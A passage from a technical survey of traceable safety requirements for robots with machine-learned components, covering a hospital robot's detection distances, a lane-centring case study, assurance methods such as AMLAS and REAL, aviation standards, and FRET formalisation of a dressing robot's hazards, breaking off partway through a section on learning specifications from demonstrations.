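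Each time engineers rewrite a requirement, they add assumptions. If an assumption is false, they must find which parts of the robot depend on it. They can do this through *traceability*, which means recording links from each requirement to whatever they derived it from, and to the data, model and tests that address it.

### Five levels for the hospital robot

| Level | What the makers write | What can get lost below this level |
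|---|---|---|
| Use and hazards | The robot never runs into a person. For people lying on the floor, the hospital accepts at most one collision in 100 encounters | Harm without a collision, such as blocking the doors an emergency team needs |
| Whole robot | At up to 1.5 m/s, the robot stops before it reaches anyone in its path | Floors that are not dry |
| Subsystems | The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² on a dry floor, starting within 0.5 seconds of a detection. The camera system reports everyone in the path by 2.5 metres | Distance, because the detector receives pixels, not metres |
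| Learned component | In 99 per cent of approaches to someone lying down, the detector finds the person in at least one of the last five frames before 2.5 metres | The order of the frames, if the test set consists of single images |
| Data and tests | The training and test sets contain recorded approaches to people in every listed posture, under every listed level of light | Postures and clothes that nobody listed |

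The 2.5 metres come from the robot's stopping distance. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs

1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875 metres

to stop. The makers add about 0.6 metres for errors in measuring distance and require detection by 2.5 metres.

On a wet floor with half the braking, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.0 metres. If a person is 2.5 metres away, the robot hits them at about 0.7 m/s, even though the brakes and the camera system both meet their requirements. The derivation from the whole-robot requirement to the brake requirement fails because only the brake requirement made an exception for wet floors.

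The makers could slow the robot to 1.1 m/s on wet floors so that it stops within 1.8 metres, but it would then have to detect wet floors. They could also require it to detect people from at least about 3.6 metres away. People look smaller at that distance, so images taken at 2.5 metres would no longer be enough for training or testing. Recorded links would let the makers find every dataset and test that used the old distance, so they would be less likely to change the controller and forget the images.

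The calculation also treats the person as standing still. The robot takes two seconds to stop, and a patient who walks towards it at 1 m/s without looking up will reach it in about half that time.

### Misses that come together

Suppose the robot's camera takes ten frames a second and people come into view at 3.25 metres. The robot covers the 0.75 metres to the detection limit in half a second, so the detector gets five frames. If it misses a person in 10 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, it misses all five with a probability of

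0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 approaches.

But if posture causes the misses, the detector might find nine people out of ten in every frame and never find the tenth, who is lying down. Its miss rate per frame is still 10 per cent, but the robot now runs into one person in ten. A limit on misses per frame cannot distinguish the two detectors, so the requirement has to limit consecutive misses. The data also have to cover different postures, because a test set without anyone lying down would not contain these sequences of misses.

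Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes a similar calculation for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most two of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if the detector finds one in at least six of them. From this, Pai derives a limit of one miss in ten images. If misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images is about 0.00005, a quarter of the allowance. If glare instead spoiled all 12 images in one approach out of ten, the system would still meet the limit per image but would miss 500 times as many signs as the assessment allows.

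Pai also points out that a trained model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image. Its failure rate therefore depends on which images it receives. The same detector will miss more people in a ward where patients often fall than in an office corridor, so engineers need to record where they measured a failure rate.

Makers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) contrasts pedestrian detection with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". Engineers can specify obstacle detection precisely and program it by hand, using lidar or radar. A system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. The hospital robot could likewise stop for anything its laser scanner finds in its path, but it would then also stop for every dropped towel.

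### The York lane-centring study

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through such levels for lane centring, a function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. They assume a car 1.8 metres wide that drives at a constant 31 m/s (about 70 mph), without overtaking, on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. A learned model finds the lane markings in the camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers.

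| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The sideways position error does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. The tracker does not rely on old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | Limits on position error, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
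| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared position error below 0.66 metres |

The time limits follow from how the car uses the detections. The tracker can bridge a short gap by assuming that the markings continue as before, so one missed frame does little harm. But 143 missed frames last 1.43 seconds at the study's apparent rate of 100 frames a second, and the car travels 44 metres in that time.

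Shahbeigi and colleagues write the component's requirements in an extended version of the template from FRET, a requirements tool covered in the next section. The extended template has fields for the context, a condition, a measured quantity, its limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the probability of failure and the confidence in the whole statement. An ordinary requirement such as "the lane detector shall output the detected lane positions" leaves most of these out. To fill them in for the hospital robot, its makers would have to write "on a dry floor" and "in at least one of five consecutive frames".

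Deriving the model's requirement from the component's took more judgement. The component must not make errors for 143 frames in a row, but developers measure a model's accuracy over a whole test set. Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that errors become 1.05 times as likely once they have begun, and calculated that the model could be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of cases, an accuracy of 0.973. After weighing this calculation against the car's other safeguards and validation results, they chose 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They do not show how the safeguards and results justify that number.

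The 0.973 is also hard to check, because the paper leaves full derivations to later work. If the error rate grew by 5 per cent with each frame, it would increase about a thousandfold over 143 frames, so it would have to start far below 2.7 per cent to stay within the stated limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The limits on recall and precision partly make up for the lower accuracy. A model that meets both is wrong in at most about 9.5 per cent of cases, so the accuracy requirement is redundant. But 9.5 per cent is more than three times the calculated limit.

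The paper seems to assume independence again at the lowest level. The component must not go 94 frames without a detection, and from this the paper derives that at most 79.8 per cent of frames may lack one. Raising 0.798 to the 94th power gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the stated limit, but this calculation is right only if missed detections are independent from frame to frame. Low sun could blind the camera for a whole second, and every frame in that second would then lack a detection.

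The last requirement does not correctly carry over the limit set for perception. It limits the mean squared error in position to "0.66 metres", but that error is measured in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

These problems are serious for anyone who wants to use the numbers, but readers can find them only because the paper links each model requirement to the component requirements above it and to a written justification. If the York team had published only "accuracy 0.889", nobody outside the team would know that a calculation had once produced 0.973.

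Shahbeigi and colleagues describe other decisions that experts must make. They set a minimum length of 30 centimetres for a lane marking, to exclude debris and fragments of paint, which they expect to be refined through testing. Experts also have to choose which conditions are relevant to the model, such as road surface, and which may not be, such as air temperature. The team starts with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, and adds others, such as rain, until the sets together cover every relevant part of the operational design domain.

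Shahbeigi and colleagues derive requirements down to the model but leave requirements for the data to future work. They also do not report testing a lane detector against the requirements they derived. Their study is therefore evidence that engineers can write such a chain of requirements, and that its weakest links are close to the learned model.

### Four ways to record requirements

The York study builds on AMLAS, a procedure set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). REAL, the method of Bennaceur and colleagues, starts from failures in simulation. PerSpecML is a catalogue of questions to settle before building a learned component. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a company. In *Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification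 Synthesis*, Figat, Mackey and Ingham (2026) propose a multi-level method for whole robots.

| Method | What it records | What researchers tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Safety requirements for a learned component, its data, tests and use, with an argument for each stage | A pedestrian emergency braking system, among others |
| REAL | Goals, assumptions, obstacles to the goals, and repairs | One simulated car |
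| PerSpecML | 60 concerns about objectives, users, infrastructure, model and data | A cybersecurity project, judged by its participants |
| Figat and colleagues' method | Actions, resources and limits of the mission, the robot and its subsystems | Simulated robots stacking boxes |

AMLAS gives the most help with data. It requires developers to specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced their data must be. For a car, a relevance requirement might exclude images taken from much higher than the car's own camera. An accuracy requirement might specify where on the body annotators mark a pedestrian's position, and the guidance suggests the part closest to the road.

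The hospital robot needs a rule like this. Suppose a patient 1.7 metres tall is lying with their feet towards the robot. If annotators mark the middle of the body, the detector learns to place the patient 0.85 metres behind their feet. That is more than the safety margin of about 0.6 metres, so the robot could stop as designed and still hit the feet.

AMLAS also requires a separate set of verification data that the model's developers never see. The people who collect it look for realistic conditions that make the model fail. If developers saw these examples, they could train the model to handle them without fixing the wider weakness. The team must record why any gaps in the data are acceptable. In one example, there are 16,856 combinations of 43 types of road sign with different weather, times of day and hidden parts.

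AMLAS assumes that the requirements it receives from the whole system are correct. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies all six AMLAS stages to a pedestrian emergency braking system, states this assumption explicitly. A hospital team could therefore follow AMLAS perfectly with a detection distance of 2.5 metres and never consider the wet floor. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, add that AMLAS makes clear what developers need to demonstrate but gives no detailed techniques for demonstrating it.

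**REAL** can correct the requirements at the top as well. Its goal model is a tree with a broad goal at the root, such as "pedestrians can cross safely". Engineers divide this into smaller goals, assign each to a component, and attach the assumptions on which it depends. When the simulated car failed to brake for children, Bennaceur and colleagues added the obstacle "pedestrian too small" to the goal of detecting pedestrians. They then looked for repairs at four levels:

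- **Model:** a larger network was more accurate but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and the car still braked too late at short distances.
- **Data:** training on 1,000 further examples of children reduced collisions in the failing scenes from 100 per cent to none in normal weather. Training on about 50 examples hardly helped.
- **System:** the car began to brake gently at 30 per cent confidence and fully above 85 per cent. It then hit the child in two of 25 runs, without any retraining.
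- **Requirements:** the team wrote down limits for visibility, processing time and confidence.

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger network's slower processing for the late braking. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so there was probably another cause. The goal model helps organise such diagnoses but does not ensure they are right.

The experiment included no users or practitioners and no comparison with a team that repaired the car without REAL. Extra training data would have helped with or without a goal model. The experiment did not measure whether REAL helps engineers notice that they need pictures of children, which would be its contribution.

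**PerSpecML** is broader and less specific. Its 60 concerns include the source and amount of data, training time, and what users need to understand about the model. The hospital robot's makers could use the list as a reminder to ask about data sources, but they would not learn from it that five frames can fail together.

Romao and colleagues used it as part of a larger method in a project with EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company. They gave the development team a questionnaire and interviewed the company's business owner and the project lead. The participants found the method useful and said it improved communication, but they had difficulty turning the concerns into concrete tasks and estimating how long the machine-learning work would take. These findings describe people's experience of the method in an office. Nobody measured whether the resulting software failed less often.

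**Figat and colleagues' method** covers the upper levels. Engineers describe the mission, each robot and its subsystems in the same vocabulary, and simulate the description before building anything. In the example, robots have ten minutes to stack three green boxes on a red one. The mission-level simulation predicted success in 72 per cent of runs with one robot, and up to 93 per cent with more robots.

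A more detailed simulation of the robots' movements also showed that a low-level setting can determine whether the whole mission succeeds. The robot failed when every part of the control software ran five times a second, but finished in 309 seconds when most of it ran ten times a second. Boxes also slipped from the gripper, which Figat and colleagues attribute to dangers missing from the description, such as the risk of slipping.

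The robots took the positions of the boxes directly from the simulator, so the example includes no learned detector and no training data. A hospital could use this method to decide how many robots it needs and how quickly their brakes must respond, but it would need something like AMLAS for the detector.

### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) classify it as an approach that sets goals without prescribing exactly how to show that a product meets them. Their own templates for safety arguments, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, require engineers to argue that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, and to record the reasons for doubting each claim. For the hospital robot, one such reason would be that the floor may be wet.

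In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in cars. It covers how to derive safety requirements for AI components, specify and check datasets, and argue that the result is safe. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", has a lower status than a full international standard.

Aviation has the strictest tradition of traceability, but its standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is not finished. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

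*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the draft, which adds a new level, the "machine learning constituent", between the aircraft system and the ordinary software. Developers write requirements for this constituent, then for its data and model, and check each level. They must also check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did after training. The first edition will cover only the two least critical of the four main levels of software assurance, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the others.

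The European regulator, EASA, expects developers to document the whole path from raw data to the finished model, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its origin. The American regulator, the FAA, worries that the draft concentrates more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants requirements for measurable properties of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

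The FAA's concern is reasonable, since a team can keep perfect records of how it trained a bad detector. But measurements alone would not help the team understand why the detector is bad, so a robot's makers need both records and measurements.

Aviation's first examples are also easier to check than a camera system. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Engineers can compare it with the slower conventional algorithm it replaces. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) divides a network's allowed inputs into steps and tests every one against a known correct answer. Nobody can test a pedestrian detector this way, because even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

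### Links that stop at the network

In ordinary software, engineers can link a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits engineers' ability to link requirements directly to them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

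How much this matters depends on what engineers use the link for. One use is repair. When the hospital robot misses a patient on the floor, its makers can follow the links to the data, find that all the people lying down in the training images wore uniforms, and record new images. This is slower than correcting a line of code, but the detector has no line about posture to correct. The makers also learn only after retraining whether they were right about the cause.

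Engineers also use links to find behaviour that nobody asked for. If a line of code is not linked to any requirement, they can ask why it is there. They cannot check a network this way, because unwanted behaviour is not confined to a separate part that they could inspect. For example, a network might rely on snow in the background to recognise an animal, though no requirement calls for this. Aviation engineers usually also check that their tests have exercised all the code. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage proves almost nothing.

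Finally, links to code help engineers limit retesting after a change, but the makers have to repeat all of a network's tests whenever they retrain it. The criticism is therefore right about unwanted behaviour and retesting, and partly right about repair. The other links are still useful, because errors can occur where no network is involved, as the wet-floor error did between the robot and its brakes.

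Software can maintain many of these links. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents a tool that stores requirements, measures and test results as connected data files and rejects circular links, so that no requirement can justify itself. A similar tool could also enforce a rule from *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) that every requirement engineers allocate to a learned component must have a model requirement, a data requirement or both. "Detect people in any posture" would then stay marked as unfinished until someone had specified images of people lying down.

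But a tool can only check that a link exists. Shahbeigi and Hawkins stress that engineers also have to explain why the lower requirements are sufficient for the higher one. A link from "stops before it reaches anyone" to "detects people by 2.5 metres" would pass every automatic check, even if 2.5 metres were too short a distance to stop in on a wet floor.

### Does documentation prevent failures?

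Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite earlier research that traced accidents to missing or misunderstood requirements, and give the Tempe crash as an example. If Uber had linked each danger in its operators' training course to a software requirement, the lack of a requirement for jaywalkers would have been easy to see.

However, accidents are a biased sample, because investigators seldom read the documents of projects that were equally poorly documented but never had an accident. Documents also do not help if they contain the error. The designers of the aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had written a precise rule for the thrust reversers, and the software followed it.

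None of the trials of the four methods shows that documentation reduced failures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that a team can complete the documents. The Brazilian participants gave opinions, and the simulated car improved after repairs that do not depend on any particular form of documentation. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger claim would need controlled comparisons with repeated runs and equal test budgets.

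The evidence is better for ordinary software. In a controlled experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, programmers completed maintenance tasks faster and more correctly when they had links from requirements to code. A neural network lacks such links, so the result may not carry over to a robot's detector.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on the links that a robot does have. They could give two groups of engineers the same hospital robot, give only one group the recorded links, and tell both groups that the robot brakes half as strongly on wet floors as its makers assumed. They would then count how many of the affected requirements, datasets and tests each group found in a day, and how many unaffected ones it changed by mistake.

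## From hazard analysis to formal requirements

Engineers can only document requirements that somebody has thought of. To find missing requirements before a robot harms anyone, they use *hazard analysis*, in which they go through the planned task and ask what could go wrong at each step. They can then write the resulting requirements in a language precise enough for a computer to check.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analyses the hazards of a robot that helps people with limited movement put on a jacket. Hazel Taylor and colleagues derived 146 requirements from that analysis, and *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) translates them into a formal language.

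### Searching for hazards

The robot takes a spoken request, finds the jacket, grips it, holds it in position and draws it onto the user. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues looked for errors the robot could make in four steps:

1. They drew a flow chart of the robot's actions and decisions.
2. At each point in the chart, they applied five guide words from a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design).
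3. They rated the severity of each hazard, from mere annoyance through discomfort and bruises to serious injuries such as sprains.
4. They noted possible causes and recommended changes to the design.

The table applies the guide words to one action, drawing the sleeve up the user's arm. The answers are invented.

| Guide word | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | What if the action does not happen? | The user waits with one hand in the sleeve |
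| Commission | What if it happens when it should not? | The robot pulls after the user has asked it to stop |
| Early | What if it comes too soon? | The robot pulls before the user's hand is in the sleeve |
| Late | What if it comes too late? | The user has already lowered the arm |
| Value | What if the amount is wrong? | The robot pulls too hard |

They analyzed the user's errors with STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which also covers accidents where every part works but the parts interact badly. They divided the task into segments and listed what a user might do wrong in each, along with errors that could happen at any time.

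The analysis produced 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. The guide words are useful because they make engineers consider problems such as lateness even at steps where nobody would have suspected them.

### One hazard, from English to logic

Hazard S17 is "User obstructs path". The analysis recommended that the robot track the user's position, alert the user at a set boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. With that wording, it is unclear whether a robot that only sounds an alert would comply. Chakraborty and colleagues split the recommendation into three requirements:

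- **S17_a:** if a collision threatens, the robot pauses and reminds the user to keep still.
- **S17_b:** if the user moves outside the robot's operating range, the robot alerts the user.
- **S17_c:** if the robot detects a risk of collision, it makes an emergency stop.

The split settles the "and/or" but leaves open when a pause is enough and when the robot needs an emergency stop. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that an emergency stop while the robot is dressing someone could itself hurt that person.

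The researchers wrote the requirements in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which NASA developed. FRET accepts a restricted form of English called FRETISH. In FRETISH, S17_a reads:

*When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued*

A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields, of which only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory.

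| Field | In S17_a | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Left out | The mode of operation in which the requirement applies. Without one, it always applies |
| Condition | When potentialCollisionDetected | What triggers the requirement |
| Component | Robot | Which part of the system has to meet it |
| Shall | shall | That the sentence is a requirement |
| Probability | Left out | How likely the response must be, if it need not be certain |
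| Timing | immediately | When the response must come |
| Response | satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued | What must be true |

Names such as "trajectoryPaused" stand for statements that are true or false at any moment. FRET has no information about what the names mean.

FRET then translates the sentence into *temporal logic*, a notation for what must be true at which times. It treats time as a series of separate moments. Let C mean that the robot has detected a potential collision, and P that it has paused and issued the reminder. A requirement of this form becomes

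G((¬C ∧ X C) → X P) ∧ (C → P)

G means "at every moment", X means "at the next moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The first half requires that whenever C is false at one moment and true at the next, P is true at that next moment. The second half covers the first moment, when C may be true without having been false before.

In the formula, "immediately" therefore means "at the same moment", and engineers still have to decide how long a moment may last on the real robot. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory trial of a similar dressing robot, whose arm paused about five milliseconds after the pulling force crossed its limit.

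### What the formula permits

Suppose the user leans into the robot's path and stays there:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential collision detected (C) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paused and reminder issued (P) | No | Yes | No | No |

This robot satisfies the formula because C changes from false to true only once, at moment 2, when P is true. At moment 3 the robot moves again with the user still in the way, much as the Cruise car in San Francisco stopped after its collision and then drove off. S17_a does not forbid this, though another requirement in the set may.

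FRETISH has a stricter word, "whenever", which would give G(C → P), requiring P to be true at every moment when C is. The robot would then also have to issue its reminder at every moment until the user moved, so the engineers would need separate sentences for the pause and the reminder.

A second weakness is that the condition refers to a *detected* collision risk. If the robot doesn't detect the user's arm, C stays false and the robot satisfies S17_a while hitting the arm. Requirement S07_a, which covers detection, originally called for "a high level of accuracy", which Chakraborty and colleagues turned into a probability of at least 0.9. This allows the robot up to a 10 per cent chance of missing a collision risk at any given moment. The robot usually gets another chance to detect it a moment later, but as with the hospital robot's detector, whatever caused the first miss may also cause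 the next.

*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how engineers can generate a runtime monitor from a FRET requirement. A monitor for S17_a would raise an alarm if the robot detected a potential collision and failed to pause. It would not help if the detector missed an arm, because the monitor also relies on the detector's output.

### What was lost or added in translation

Chakraborty and colleagues formalized all 146 requirements. Some split into several and others turned out to be the same, leaving 117 different FRETISH requirements. For instance, S17_a matches a requirement from another hazard, in which the user obstructs the path of the robot's hand.

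Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", which puts two events in order. Ten set a time limit with "within". The original English requirements often gave no exact timing, so the researchers had to ask an expert on the dressing robot what their writers meant. These discussions took about ten hours over ten weeks.

Some of the new numbers are open to question. Requirement R103 originally required corrective action "in a timely manner", and the formal version allows 30 seconds. That may be reasonable for a twisted sleeve but is a long time if the sleeve is hurting the user. Writing the requirement in FRET makes the 30-second limit explicit, so a nurse or therapist can object to it, but does not establish whether the limit is appropriate.

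Other meanings were hard to express. Under one requirement, the robot had to listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback, and under another, it had to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which requires the audio to stop once the robot detects speech. A robot without a microphone would satisfy this formula because it would never detect speech. The researchers also found that "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" had different but related meanings. A correct value, for example, also has to be valid and accurate, and FRET has no way to record such relations.

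In other projects, some requirements could not be formalised at all. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) report that they formalised 121 of 142 requirements for a lung ventilator and that FRETISH could not express some of the others. They also wanted to write "for every sensor", which FRETISH does not support.

### Checking for contradictions

FRET can check whether a set of requirements is *realisable*, meaning that some possible system could satisfy all of them together. Chakraborty and colleagues found a conflict this way between requirements for handling spoken commands:

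- **C02_a:** whenever a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot immediately confirms it.
- **S02:** whenever a spoken command is incomplete, the robot uses more than one means of communication before it confirms the command.

If a user mumbles an incomplete, ambiguous command, the requirements conflict because the robot must confirm the command immediately but also do something else first. C02_a conflicted in the same way with a requirement about loud background noise.

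The researchers rewrote C02_a so that, for an ambiguous or risky command, the robot also uses several means of communication before confirming. They repeated the check but did not report the result. The new version also drops an obligation. In FRET, "before" only fixes the order of two events, so the formula is true even if the second never happens. A robot that ignored every ambiguous command would satisfy the new C02_a, although it would have violated the old one. A realisability check cannot detect this, because removing an obligation can only make the requirements easier to satisfy.

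The check also showed that in four of the six categories of requirements, some combinations failed at the very first moment. This can happen with requirement R77, which requires correct dressing to come before the robot treats the task as complete. If the robot starts up with the task already marked complete, there is no earlier moment, so the requirement fails at once. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the requirements didn't specify the robot's starting state in enough detail. This could matter after a power cut, when the robot might restart with the user's arm halfway into a sleeve.

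During the check, the software crashed on one group of safety requirements and ran out of time on two others. The check also ignored probabilities. The researchers ran it on each category separately, so it could not find a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

Such a conflict could arise if the user leans into the robot's path while talking. S17_a, a safety requirement, has the robot remind the user to keep still, perhaps aloud, while a communication requirement has it stop its audio when the user speaks. Even a check of all 117 requirements together would miss this conflict, because the software treats "userReminderIssued" and "audio_feedback_stopped" as unrelated names. Someone would first have to add that a spoken reminder is a form of audio.

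### Hazards missing from the list

A formal check can show that every listed hazard has a requirement, but not that the list is complete. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues name several things their analysis did not fully cover, including harm to pets or relatives near the robot, the timing of joint actions, and long-term effects on the user. They also assumed that the user follows the planned sequence. They suggest adding the guide word "periodically", which might lead an analyst to ask whether frequent help makes the user dependent on the robot.

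Another way to look for gaps is to compare the list with requirements for other robots. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and ISO standards, and derived the six categories that Chakraborty and colleagues used. One category, monitoring the team's performance, includes noticing when a person is getting tired. Only one of the dressing robot's 146 requirements belongs to this category. Holding up an arm is tiring for a frail person, so this is a good place to look for missing requirements, though the low count does not prove that there are any.

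The categories are incomplete too. When Mavridou and colleagues tried them on 448 requirements from other sources, 36 did not fit. They also found no case studies with ethical requirements. Hazard analysis may miss these because it starts from ways the task can go wrong. A robot could undress someone correctly but do it in front of an open window. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* instead treats a similar care robot as a machine that has to make decisions involving social norms.

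The list can also go out of date when the robot learns something new. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, criticised a planned safety guideline for assuming that engineers can predict every hazardous condition before a robot goes into use. If a carer later teaches the dressing robot to put on a scarf, nobody will have applied the guide words to a scarf around someone's neck.

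### Measuring discomfort

A formula can require the robot to slow down when the user is in discomfort, but something has to decide when that is the case. The robot tested by Rafiq and colleagues used two indicators. One was the pulling force:

| Force | Classification |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 newtons | Normal operation |
| 15 to 35 newtons | The garment may have snagged |
| Over 35 newtons | Hazardous |

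The limits came from trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people who imitated the postures of stroke patients. Rafiq and colleagues say the limits will need adjusting for older people and stroke patients. A stiff or painful shoulder may hurt at a force that a healthy person finds comfortable.

The other indicator was what users typed to a chatbot, where a language model trained on sample phrases sorted each message into a category such as "more gentle" or "abort". Here the formal requirement depends on a learned component and on the user's ability to report pain. Someone who has lost feeling in an arm may not notice an injury, and someone with dementia may not be able to describe it.

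The two indicators can disagree. In one trial, a participant reported simulated pain although the force had peaked at only about 5 newtons early in the dressing. The robot slowed down and eventually stopped, as intended. With the force sensor alone, it would have treated the situation as normal. The evidence is thin because only two healthy members of the research group took part and only three trials tested the response to pain.

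Proving that the whole robot satisfies its requirements is even harder, partly because neural networks are difficult to interpret (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026). For the dressing robot, *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) covers only snagged garments and leaves other dangers to later work.

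### Does exact wording help?

Supporters of formal requirements can accept these limits and still argue that the main benefit comes from the process of writing the requirements. Readers can repeatedly overlook a vague phrase in English, but FRET requires the writer to name the component responsible and its exact response. The optional fields also prompt the writer to consider when the requirement applies and how soon the component must respond.

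*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed support. It started with an aerospace company's 14 English requirements for an aircraft engine controller and added 28 more detailed ones. The phrase "under sensor faults" turned out to mean that a reading was too far from its normal value or missing. The English text also left out when the requirements start and stop applying. The company's engineers said FRET was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements.

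This is good evidence that the process finds gaps, but weaker evidence that FRET was necessary. The researchers met the company's engineers monthly for ten months and took details from 20 existing test cases. Careful discussion of the English text might have revealed many of the same gaps, and there was no comparison group. Chakraborty and colleagues did not count how many ambiguities they resolved, so their study cannot show whether FRET was necessary either.

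Errors that people missed and a computer then caught are more convincing. In a project on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, Farrell and colleagues turned formal requirements into runtime monitors, which revealed mistakes in the requirements. For the dressing robot, one expert had reviewed all 146 English requirements and two had checked every formal version, yet they missed the conflict over spoken commands that the realisability check later found.

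However, the translation may have introduced that conflict. It depends on the word "immediately" in C02_a, and the researchers often had to choose the timing themselves. If the English version did not require immediate confirmation, the check corrected a mistake made during formalisation.

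## Letting robots infer missing requirements

Hazard analysis suits a robot whose task its makers know in advance. For example, analysts can go through the steps the dressing robot takes to put a jacket on someone. But the owner of a general-purpose household robot may decide after buying it that it should fold laundry or repair a tap, so its makers cannot analyse those tasks beforehand. Several research groups therefore propose that such a robot should infer missing requirements itself.

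*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who tells a robot to clean the kitchen. The owner expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas, but would be unlikely to think of saying so. Sinha and colleagues consider such common-sense constraints too numerous to list.

### Physical and semantic safety

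*Physical safety* means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states, such as collisions and falls. Engineers can often describe these states as limits on positions, speeds and forces. *Semantic safety* depends on what objects and actions mean.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule from Google's Gemini Robotics team that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove. Suppose a robot tidying a kitchen lowers the toy gently onto the stove without bumping into anything. The movement respects every limit on position, speed and force, and would be harmless with a saucepan, but the toy may catch fire.

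Sinha and colleagues see the difference as a matter of degree. Semantic constraints depend more on context, and more time usually passes between the violation and the harm. The toy may start to burn after the arm has moved away, so a monitor that checks only the arm's movements would not detect the problem.

### Learning a specification from demonstrations

People often find it easier to show a task than to specify it. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, turn demonstrations into a formal specification and then compute behaviour that satisfies it. Their method needs three inputs:

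- demonstrations, each recorded as a sequence of events such as "water, carpet, charging station"
- a safety formula, which people write in temporal logic
- a model of what the robot and its surroundings can do

In one test, a simulated robot on a grid has to reach a charging station. It must not charge while wet, so after crossing water it has to dry itself on a carpet. The software learns from five demonstrations:

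1. It combines them into a tree. Demonstrations share a branch for as long as their events agree, and the software counts how many follow each branch.
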